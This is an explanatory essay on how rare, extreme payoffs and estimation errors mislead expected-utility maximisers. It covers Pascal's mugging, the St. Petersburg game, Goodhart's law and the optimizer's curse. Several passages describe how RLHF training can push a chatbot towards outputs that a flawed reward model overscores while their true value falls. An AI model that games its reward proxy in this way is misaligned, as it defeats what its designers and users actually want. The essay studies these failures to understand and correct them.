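# How improbable, extreme payoffs can mislead AI systems that maximise expected utility

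## What does it mean to maximise expected utility, and where do extreme payoffs enter?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its utility, a number for how much the agent values that outcome, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is the choice of good means to one's ends, whatever they are. Reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding it, uses a closely related rule and adjusts the system to increase its expected reward.

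A known weakness of maximising expected utility is that one outcome can outweigh all the others if its value is large enough, however improbable it is. This happens because the rule multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. A value that is large only because the agent made a mistake has the same effect on the sum.

The number for value is called utility. In symbols, the expected utility of an action A is

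EU(A) = Σ P(o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes action A, and u(o) is the utility of o. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* on expected utility itself, has a worked example about a walker and an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather; leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 if the day stays dry. Taking it scores 5, leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and so the walker takes it. The sizes of the numbers matter here as well as their order. Change the 5, the 0 and the 10 to 4, 2 and 8, which ranks the outcomes exactly as before, and leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4.

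If we return to the first set of numbers and give leaving the umbrella one further possible outcome, with a probability of one in a million and a utility of one billion, that outcome adds 1,000 to the expected utility of leaving. The total rises from 4 to about 1,004, and 99.6 per cent of it comes from something that will almost certainly not happen. Rain and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella no longer affect the decision. Even if the walker had overestimated the one-in-a-million probability by a factor of nearly a thousand, the advice would be the same.

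### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

One defence of the rule is that it works well in the long run, because average winnings over many repetitions settle near the expectation. This is a good argument for an insurer, but it is weak for the walker, because someone who took the one-in-a-million gamble a thousand times would still have a 99.9 per cent chance of never winning.

The stronger defence is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from an agent's preferences between gambles and puts four conditions on them:

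- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: its preference between two gambles survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

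Any agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The agent need not calculate anything, and the theorem doesn't limit what it may care about. This version of the theorem takes the probabilities as given, while Leonard Savage's 1954 version derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences.

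The theorem also defines what a utility of one billion means. If the status quo has utility 0 and some modest good has utility 1, an outcome has utility one billion when the agent is indifferent between the modest good for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome. A defender of the theory can therefore reply that an agent which finds the swap absurd never assigned the outcome a utility of one billion. This reply is fair, but it leaves open whether an agent's utilities are that large, and the four conditions don't settle that.

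### Finite prizes, infinite expectation

With the umbrella, someone had to add a freakish outcome by hand. The St. Petersburg game produces them without end. Toss a fair coin until it comes up heads; if that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows past any limit. Half of all games pay $2, and three in four pay no more than $4. A player who goes by expected winnings should nonetheless hand over any finite fee for a single turn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses, no prize in the game is infinite. Each doubling of the prize exactly cancels the halving of its probability, so the rarest outcomes add as much to the sum as the commonest. Call the game off after 40 tosses, which caps the top prize at about $1.1 trillion, and the whole thing is worth $40.

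Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713. Gabriel Cramér, who gave it the coin-tossing form in 1728, answered that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If utility is the square root of the sum won, his version of the game (prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on) is worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithm for the same purpose in 1738. Both answers work only for money, and Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that large enough prizes can make up for the shrinking value of each extra coin. Modern versions pay 2ⁿ units of utility directly.

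Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, since no bank could cover the bet. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that if the player gives the offer any probability above zero of being honest, its expected value is still infinite, because that probability times infinity is infinity.

An upper bound on utility does solve the problem this game poses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that the usual four axioms already impose one through continuity. But its argument only rules out outcomes of infinite value, because no mixture containing such an outcome could be exactly as good as a sure $2. Utilities can all be finite and still have no upper bound. Deriving a bound also requires that the agent rank gambles with infinitely many prizes under the same axioms, and never rank a gamble below its worst prize.

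### Proxies, errors and Goodhart's law

All the figures so far were correct because the examples fixed them. The designers of an AI system are not so lucky. They want something, say helpful answers, and the system optimises a number that stands in for it. Write V for the true value, which is what the designers actually want; U for the proxy, the measured or learned quantity that the system optimises in its place; and X for the error, the difference between the two. Then

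U = V + X.

Capital U denotes the proxy, not the utility function u, though a system that maximises expected U is in effect using the proxy as its utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this notation for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People judge the chatbot's outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If an answer deserves a 6 and the reward model gives it a 9 because it is long and flattering, then V is 6, U is 9 and X is 3. The equation U = V + X is true by definition, however large X gets and whether or not X is related to V.

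The general worry about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

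*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the failures that Goodhart's law covers. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the world into unusual states where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises grades without students learning any more. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as in the possibly legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

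Manheim and Garrabrant correctly call the regressional variant unavoidable, because an inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the top of its range, but the amount of harm varies with the distribution of the noise. In their simple model, the noise is normally distributed. If the goal is too, with the same spread and both averaging zero, then a proxy reading of 4 goes with a goal value of 2 on average, which is lower than the reading but still a gain. With noise of another shape, the gain can be much smaller or disappear.

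### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its rare, extreme values. A tail is light if the probability of exceeding x shrinks at least exponentially fast as x grows, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, X has a heavy right tail if, for every positive t, e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows. The bell-shaped normal distribution has a light tail, while a power law, such as one where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1, has a heavy tail.

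| Chance of a value above | Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | Power law 1/x² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 100 |

Under the power law, doubling the threshold always divides the chance by four, while under the normal distribution, going from 5 to 10 divides it by more than 10¹⁶. The St. Petersburg game behaves like a power law. The chance of winning at least x dollars is 2/x when x is one of the prizes, which declines too slowly for the average to be finite.

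Heavy tails also change how a large total is likely to arise. If two independent draws from the normal distribution add up to 10, the most likely split is 5 and 5. If two independent draws from the power law add up to 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times more likely than an even one, so one extreme value probably makes up nearly all of the total. U is the sum of V and X, so when U is enormous, we need to ask which of them produced it.

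A language model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so any reward computed from those inputs has a maximum and therefore, strictly speaking, cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues instead count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

### How far a policy has moved

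A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions, and the base policy is the one it had before optimisation. The usual gauge of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy P and a base policy Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

summed over the possible actions x and measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the base policy chooses between two replies with equal probability and training shifts the split to 90 and 10 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

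Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward during training, hoping to keep the system near the behaviour on which the reward model was trained, where its errors should be small. But the formula weights each change by how often the new policy takes the action. If the base policy gives a reply one time in a million and the new policy makes it a thousand times as frequent, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, a sixtieth of the earlier figure.

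### Where the tail sits

An extreme payoff can enter an agent's expected utility calculation through a rare, extreme outcome that the agent believes possible or through a rare, extreme error in its estimates.

Extreme payoffs can arise without any error. In the St. Petersburg game, every probability and prize is known exactly. Kwa and colleagues give a more practical example, a stock-trading agent. Its owner wants profit, and financial returns have heavy tails, so rare, enormous gains and losses are part of the true utility, V. If an engineer limited the reward to a fixed range, the agent would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account, and the limit would introduce an error where there was none.

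Errors in estimating an outcome's value can be extreme even when the true values are not. For example, every answer a chatbot could give might have a true value between 0 and 10, while the reward model assigns some garbled string a score of a million.

The two tails can also coincide. An agent can only estimate the chance of a vast payoff, and its estimates of very small probabilities are often poor. This is partly why Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes an implausible promise of something immense, is hard. An agent that compares many such prospects will also tend to choose one whose value it has overestimated, which is called the optimizer's curse. Training can also bring the tails together. Kwa and colleagues explain that extreme values in a heavy-tailed distribution are common enough for a policy to make them more frequent with little increase in KL divergence. Suppose the chatbot's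 ordinary answers have a true value of 5 and are scored correctly, while the garbled string is worth nothing and comes up one time in a million. The expected proxy score is about 6. If the string's frequency rises to one in a thousand, a change of those 0.006 nats, the expected score rises to about 1,005, nearly all of it from a single rare outcome, as with the umbrella. The expected true value falls from 5 to 4.995.

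## Why can a tiny probability of a vast payoff decide everything?

An agent has to estimate probabilities for itself, and a widely accepted way to begin is to favour simple hypotheses over complicated ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that this approach fits badly with maximising expected utility. In his example, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number so large that nobody could write out its digits. Most people would dismiss the threat. Yudkowsky wanted to know what an AI would do if it calculated the threat's probability and multiplied it by the number of lives at stake.

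### A prior that favours short programs

The AI in his example reasons by a limited form of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method represents every hypothesis about the world as a computer program that generates observations. The agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it sees any evidence, gives a program K bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the probability. As observations arrive, the agent discards the programs that predicted something else and redistributes their probability among the rest.

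The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No computer can find that length in every case, so a real machine could only approximate the method.

As Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Pascal's Muggle*, evidence can quickly overcome a penalty for complexity that looks severe. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million. But anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the result ends up believing in a sequence that had a chance of one in 1,048,576 beforehand.

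The trouble is that the prior penalises a program's length and ignores how long it runs or how much memory it fills. A program that simulates a trillion people need be hardly longer than one that simulates ten, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth supplies them:

- 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
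- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3), which repeats the tower-building step 3↑↑↑3 times or so.

If each extra arrow adds eight bits to a program, going from three arrows to four makes a hypothesis 256 times less probable but multiplies the number of people at stake by a factor too large to write in ordinary notation.

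The rest of the stranger's story also takes bits to describe. It requires a universe outside this one, containing a computer of practically unlimited size and somebody who cares about five dollars. Yudkowsky grants that this is far more complex than the English words suggest. If the description takes a million bits, the story's prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives, for any practical purpose, 3↑↑↑↑3.

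A payoff can be astronomical and still be too small to have this effect. If the stranger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the offer is worth less than one life in expectation once his story takes more than about 332 bits. If he offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, the story would have to take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits for the expected value to fall below one life, but he can make the offer in a few words.

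### What it costs to buy a decision

The exploit itself needs very little mathematics. Let an act cost the agent c for certain, and let someone promise a reward R for it, with both amounts in units of utility. The agent believes the promise with probability p. Compared with refusing, the act has an expected gain of

p × R − c,

which is positive whenever R is greater than c/p. Whatever the cost and however slight the belief, there is a promise large enough to buy the act.

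If c is 1,000 and p is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the agent is indifferent to a promise of c/p, or 10¹⁵. A promise of 2 × 10¹⁵ gives it an expected gain of 1,000, although it will almost certainly lose the 1,000 it pays. An agent a thousand times more sceptical needs a promise of more than 10¹⁸, so the mugger only has to add three zeros. Several commenters on the 2007 post objected that giving in would attract more muggers. That is true, and it raises c, but if c rises from 1,000 to a million with the original p, the threshold again moves to 10¹⁸.

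*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the same calculation as a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal's utility is unbounded, and he values every extra happy day of life equally. He sensibly refuses the mugger's offers of money. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of paying back ten times the contents of the wallet, and a much lower chance of paying back 2,000 times, since the man doesn't look that rich. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he needs an offer of 10¹⁶ days to break even. When the mugger offers 10¹⁸, Pascal calculates an expected surplus of nearly 100 days and hands over the wallet.

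If Pascal made a mistake, it was giving the same probability to promises of every size. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that Bostrom's figures were too small to show the problem Yudkowsky had meant, because he would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having the power to deliver such a payoff. Sixty bits of complexity are enough to justify a probability that low.

The derivation also assumes that utility can go as high as c/p and that the agent takes every probability into account, however small. Bounding the utility function drops the first assumption and changes what the agent wants, while ignoring probabilities below a cut-off drops the second and changes how it decides. Other replies keep both assumptions and dispute the probabilities.

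### The mugger is optional

Yudkowsky was less worried about swindlers than about the agent's ordinary decisions. An AI that considers all computable hypotheses will include some in which 3↑↑↑↑3 lives depend on whether it waters a plant. Some of these favour watering the plant and others favour leaving it alone. Unless the two sides are exactly equally probable, the difference outweighs everything the AI knows about plants, even if it is only 2^(−googolplex). A person would distrust reasoning that led to such a conclusion, but a machine that strictly followed Solomonoff induction and maximised expected utility would have no other standard to check it against.

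The argument also works without far-fetched metaphysics. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) sets a mugging in a pub, where the mugger wants a pint and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday act changes the long-term future of humanity. The stakes are far smaller than 3↑↑↑↑3, but a sensible person might accept the probabilities.

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that for some agents the sums have no answer at all. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. The proof makes two assumptions:

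- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its data, and a positive computable function of the environment's program sets a floor under that probability. A prior based on program length can meet this condition.
- The agent's utility depends on the environment's output and is unbounded. Its absolute value is also at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

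Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined. De Blanc numbers all possible programs and defines B(j) as the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. B is related to the Busy Beaver function from the theory of computation, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each j, de Blanc uses the program that returns B(j) to build an environment that agrees with all the agent's data so far and, on the new input, returns something whose utility, positive or negative, has a size of at least B(j). The probability of that environment has a computable lower bound, so B(j) exceeds one divided by that bound infinitely often. Each time it does, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value. The sum that defines expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of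 at least that size, so it can't converge.

An agent with a computable utility function and a prior of this kind therefore has well-defined expected utilities only if the function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and compares whole policies. If utility is unbounded both above and below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. If it is unbounded only above, each policy's expected utility is either undefined or infinite, so the agent still can't rank them.

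The theorem is narrower than people sometimes claim. The 2009 version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. He compares such an agent to a person who cares about their perception of their family and not about the family. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that cares about the world itself. It also fails for some utility functions that no program can compute, or if the agent considers fewer hypotheses.

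An informal argument suggests that a tiny probability of a vast payoff can also decide what an agent does when it cares about the world. For any program that halts and prints a number, we can write a hypothesis in which some powerful being produces an outcome worth that number if the agent waters a plant. This hypothesis is only slightly longer than the program, so the largest payoff that a hypothesis of a given length can describe grows as fast as the Busy Beaver function. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that outcomes of every such value are possible and that the agent's prior depends only on complexity.

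AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff's prior, avoids this problem in its standard form because its rewards have a maximum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and examines a different problem. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities they give to what comes next can add up to less than one. The missing probability can be treated as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance. The choice affects how the agent should calculate expected utility.

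The possible outcomes of repairing a bridge can be plotted from most likely on the left to least likely on the right, with utility on the vertical axis. The cost of the work and the accidents it prevents are on the left. Further right, a driver saved by the repair goes on to end a war or start one. Still further right are hypotheses involving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, where utilities grow in both the positive and negative directions faster than their probabilities shrink. This pattern is called a funnel-shaped action profile. An agent that adds up probability times utility from left to right gets a sensible total at first, but the total then swings between vast gains and vast losses for as long as the agent keeps adding. If the agent stops at some small probability, it gets an answer, but that answer comes mostly from the outcomes just above the cutoff, and a slightly lower cutoff could reverse it.

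### Do opposite promises cancel?

The most common reply to the mugger is that he might do the opposite of what he says and kill the 3↑↑↑↑3 people because the victim paid. One commenter on the 2007 post pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might also doom huge numbers of people in some higher universe, but that it might just as well save them, so nobody avoids typing it.

Paying, then, has to be compared with everything that might follow from refusing. If the agent gets R with probability p₁ when it pays and p₀ when it refuses, the expected gain from paying is

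(p₁ − p₀) × R − c,

and the reply works perfectly if p₁ and p₀ are equal. They have to be exactly equal, though. Let p₁ be 10⁻¹² as before and let p₀ be smaller by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻¹⁸, and with a cost of 1,000 any promise above 10²¹ still buys the act. Yudkowsky's answer to the commenters was that an AI would calculate both probabilities with no wish for them to match, and that two different scenarios have no reason to come out the same to that many decimal places. Even if they did beforehand, the stranger's words would disturb the balance, because a person who says he will save people is at least slightly more likely to save them than to kill them.

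Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give the best-developed defence of cancellation. In their sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a passer-by tells Pascal that there may be many muggers in the alley, and that one of them might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for keeping his wallet. Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger draws attention to the remote possibilities on one side of the choice and away from those on the other. On their view, an agent may disregard remote outcomes only when every remote outcome of one act is matched by one of equal probability and value under the other. The possible climate harm from a frivolous drive still counts, because the drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better.

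Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, because he can't tell whether the remote outcomes for acting or those against it have the larger total. That is a reasonable description of what a person in an alley knows, but the argument is weaker for a machine that does calculate. There is also a mathematical problem when the sums don't converge. Suppose each side is an endless series of remote outcomes that each contribute 1 to its total, as in the St. Petersburg game. If we pair the first outcome for acting with the first against, the second with the second, and so on, everything cancels. If we instead set aside one outcome for acting and pair the rest in order, that outcome is left over as a reason to act. Both methods account for every outcome, so finding a pairing that cancels doesn't show that the sides are equal.

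Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's demand makes his claim less credible, since somebody with unlimited powers is unlikely to need a wallet. They are surely right that this lowers p, but as long as p₁ and p₀ differ at all, the mugger can make up for a lower p by promising a larger payoff.

### Should belief shrink as the promise grows?

A better defence is to let p fall as R rises, as Pascal did when the offers were in money. If p is never more than c/R, no promise is worth its cost. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries this by setting the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day for any x. The mugger answers that for every promise of x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal had supposed that a promise of x days would come with probability 1/2ˣ, and the colleagues cancel that factor.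 When he adds up the expected rewards for every x, each term now approaches a millionth of a day instead of zero, so the total grows without limit. It still does if he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for how unlikely the colleagues are. Pascal can repair the formula by putting 2ˣ in the denominator, but he admits that his only reason is that he wants to keep his wallet.

Yudkowsky made a related point in the 2007 comments. Before the first atomic bomb, physicists had to check whether it could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't rule this out just because it would kill so many people, since physical events don't become less likely as they become worse.

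So the penalty needs a justification that doesn't depend on how good or bad an outcome is. One candidate is computing time. A world with R people takes at least R steps to simulate, so a prior that divides each hypothesis's weight by its running time keeps p × R below 1. Yudkowsky granted that this would solve the problem but doubted that it was true. The real universe, with its quantum physics and billions of galaxies, also takes a great deal of computation. A crude simulation of a single mind would take far less, and so would a sky in which the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, so an agent with this prior would lean towards believing in the backdrop.

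The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more convincing reason, which Yudkowsky named the leverage penalty. Suppose that R people exist, and that each person's fate depends on at most ten decisions of comparable weight, each involving at most ten people. Then at most 100 people help decide any one person's fate, which gives at most 100 × R pairs of a decider and a person affected. Someone who helps decide the fate of all R people appears as the decider in R of those pairs, so at most 100 people can be in that position. An agent that knows nothing else about itself should put its chance of being one of them at no more than 100/R. If p equals k/R for some fixed k, the expected reward is k whatever the mugger promises, so he gains nothing by adding arrows.

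### The price of a strong penalty

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. The victim accepts the leverage penalty and so puts the chance that the offer is genuine at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself seated at a console. The victim concedes that the mugger may well control a simulation, but still can't believe that he will save that many people. To reach even odds, the victim would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. No experience can be that strong, because the chance that the victim's neurons rearranged themselves at random and produced the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex.

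Yudkowsky's next example involves no trickster, so the stubbornness that might seem prudent in the alley is harder to defend. A physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. They imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support about a googolplex of people. If the equations are right, people alive today can affect a googolplex of lives, because they could destroy themselves before any of those descendants exist. A colleague who applies the leverage penalty has to reject the equations whatever the telescopes show.

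Yudkowsky found that the damage is smaller than this suggests, because the penalty is easy to overcome at the scale of the known universe. He supposes that the reachable galaxies could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived decide whether this happens. The prior probability of being in such a group is around 10⁻⁶⁸, and about 226 bits of evidence can offset it. Looking around a room on Earth may well provide that much, since very few of those 10⁸⁰ centuries would contain the same experience.

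For the larger numbers, the agent can act on a claim that it doesn't believe. Suppose the sky is a billion times more likely to tear open if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. When the victim sees it happen, the probability that the mugger is honest rises from 1/R to about 10⁹/R, and the expected benefit of paying rises from one life to about a billion, whatever R is. The victim therefore hands over the five dollars while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. The agent then acts in proportion to the evidence, which is much better than ignoring it. Yudkowsky still found the reasoning "a bit suspicious", and reasonably so, because the agent still can't believe the dark-energy equations, however well it acts on them. He was inclined to think that anyone who sees the sky open should conclude that the prior was wrong and think again, but he conceded that he had no exact rule for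 when an AI should do this.

The leverage penalty on its own also doesn't make the agent's sums converge. If the agent gives a chance of 1/R to saving R lives, that possibility adds one expected life. The possibility of saving R + 1 lives adds another, and so on without limit. Yudkowsky proposed applying the complexity penalty as well. A hypothesis of K bits with R lives at stake then contributes 2⁻ᴷ × (1/R) × R = 2⁻ᴷ. With a suitable way of encoding programs, these contributions add up to at most 1.

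He offered the combination as his best idea for an AI's prior, and described the problem as wide open. One gap is that the leverage penalty counts only the people or events that depend on a decision. Nick Tarleton, a commenter on the 2007 post, had suggested replacing the 3↑↑↑↑3 victims with 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility. If the agent's utility function assigns a value that extreme to something small and simple, the decision affects very little besides the utility, and Hanson's argument gives no reason to think the threat improbable.

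## Why does picking the highest estimate select for error, and can a prior correct it?

Extreme payoffs can mislead an agent even without a mugger. Suppose it compares ordinary options, estimates the value of each with some error, and takes the one with the highest estimate. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error is large and positive, so the highest estimate is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this problem and calculated its size in some simple cases.

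Suppose an agent has three options that are all worth 0. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average zero, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate expects to gain 0.85 on average but gets nothing. Smith and Winkler call this gap the expected disappointment. It rises to 1.03 with four options and to 1.54 with ten.

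Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) proves the result without assuming a normal distribution. If the agent picks option A and the truly best option is B, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. The error in A's estimate is therefore at least as large as the error in B's. B is the same option however the estimates turn out, so the error in its estimate averages zero, and the error in A's estimate must average zero or more.

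Equal options are the worst case. If the true values are −d, 0 and d, with the same noise as before, the agent picks the best option more often as d grows, and the disappointment shrinks:

| Separation d | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A simulation error in the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a separation of 1, which made the curse appear to nearly vanish once the options differ by as much as the noise.

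Errors that all the options share do less harm. An oil company comparing several plans for one field may misjudge how much oil is there, but that mistake raises or lowers all the estimates together and doesn't favour any plan.

Large projects often cost more than planned, and researchers have usually blamed optimism or deliberate underbidding. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 decisions about transport projects, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. They attribute only about 24 per cent of the $2.77 billion total overrun to systematic bias in the estimates, and the rest to selection. The split depends on a statistical model, since nobody can observe what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

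### What a wider search finds

An AI system may compare far more than ten options. If F(v) is the chance that a single error stays below v, the chance that n independent errors all stay below v is F(v)ⁿ. For normally distributed errors, the largest therefore grows very slowly with n, averaging 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand options and 4.9 for a million. Searching a thousand times as many options thus increases the average overestimate by only about 50 per cent.

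If the errors follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², then on average one error in n exceeds √n. The largest error is therefore around 32 for a thousand options and around 1,000 for a million, growing about tenfold with every hundredfold increase in the number of options. These errors average 2, but subtracting 2 to make the estimates unbiased barely changes the largest ones. If the true values all lie between 0 and 10, the option with the highest estimate among a million is almost certainly the one with the largest error, regardless of its true value.

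### When some estimates are noisier than others

When the estimates are equally noisy, the curse makes the agent expect too much from the option it picks, but doesn't necessarily make it pick the wrong one. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). An agent with no other information should still take the option with the highest estimate, but expect less from it than estimated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws a related distinction for randomised experiments, where the best correction depends on whether the experimenter wants to value the winner accurately or to avoid picking the wrong option.

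Picking the highest estimate also leads to worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an agent has unbiased estimates of the value of ten actions. Five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

The highest estimate among the good actions is usually around 12.3. A bad action beats that if its error is more than about a third of a standard deviation above zero, which happens 37 per cent of the time. All five bad actions fall short a little under 10 per cent of the time, so the agent picks a bad action about 90 per cent of the time. When it does, it expects to gain about 108 on average but loses 20.

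Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this effect combined with Goodhart's law. A system that optimises a proxy U instead of the true value V tends to end up where U far exceeds V. It is especially likely to end up where the designers' method of specifying values worked badly, because the errors vary most there. A more powerful system searches more options, so he expects the problem to grow with capability.

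### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with a prior by Bayes' rule before choosing. They write V for the estimate, which corresponds to the proxy U elsewhere, and μ for the true value. If the true values and the errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

α × V + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = 1/(1 + (σV/σμ)²).

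Here σV is the standard deviation of the errors and σμ is the standard deviation of the true values. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. If σV equals σμ, α is one half. If σV is ten times σμ, α is 1/101 and the agent should almost ignore the estimate.

In Yudkowsky's example, the ten true values average −5 and have a standard deviation of 15. With those figures as the prior, α, the weight on the estimate, is 0.98 for the good actions and 0.022 for the bad ones. An estimate of 12.3 for a good action becomes 12.0, while an estimate of 108 for a bad one becomes −2.5. A bad action now needs an estimate of nearly 770 to be chosen, which would take an error of almost eight standard deviations.

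In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested the formula on simulated charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50 for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. A donor who took the highest raw estimate chose a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by considering only the grounded ones. The formula multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. A donor who used it chose a grounded charity 90 per cent of the time and did better than with any of the simpler rules.

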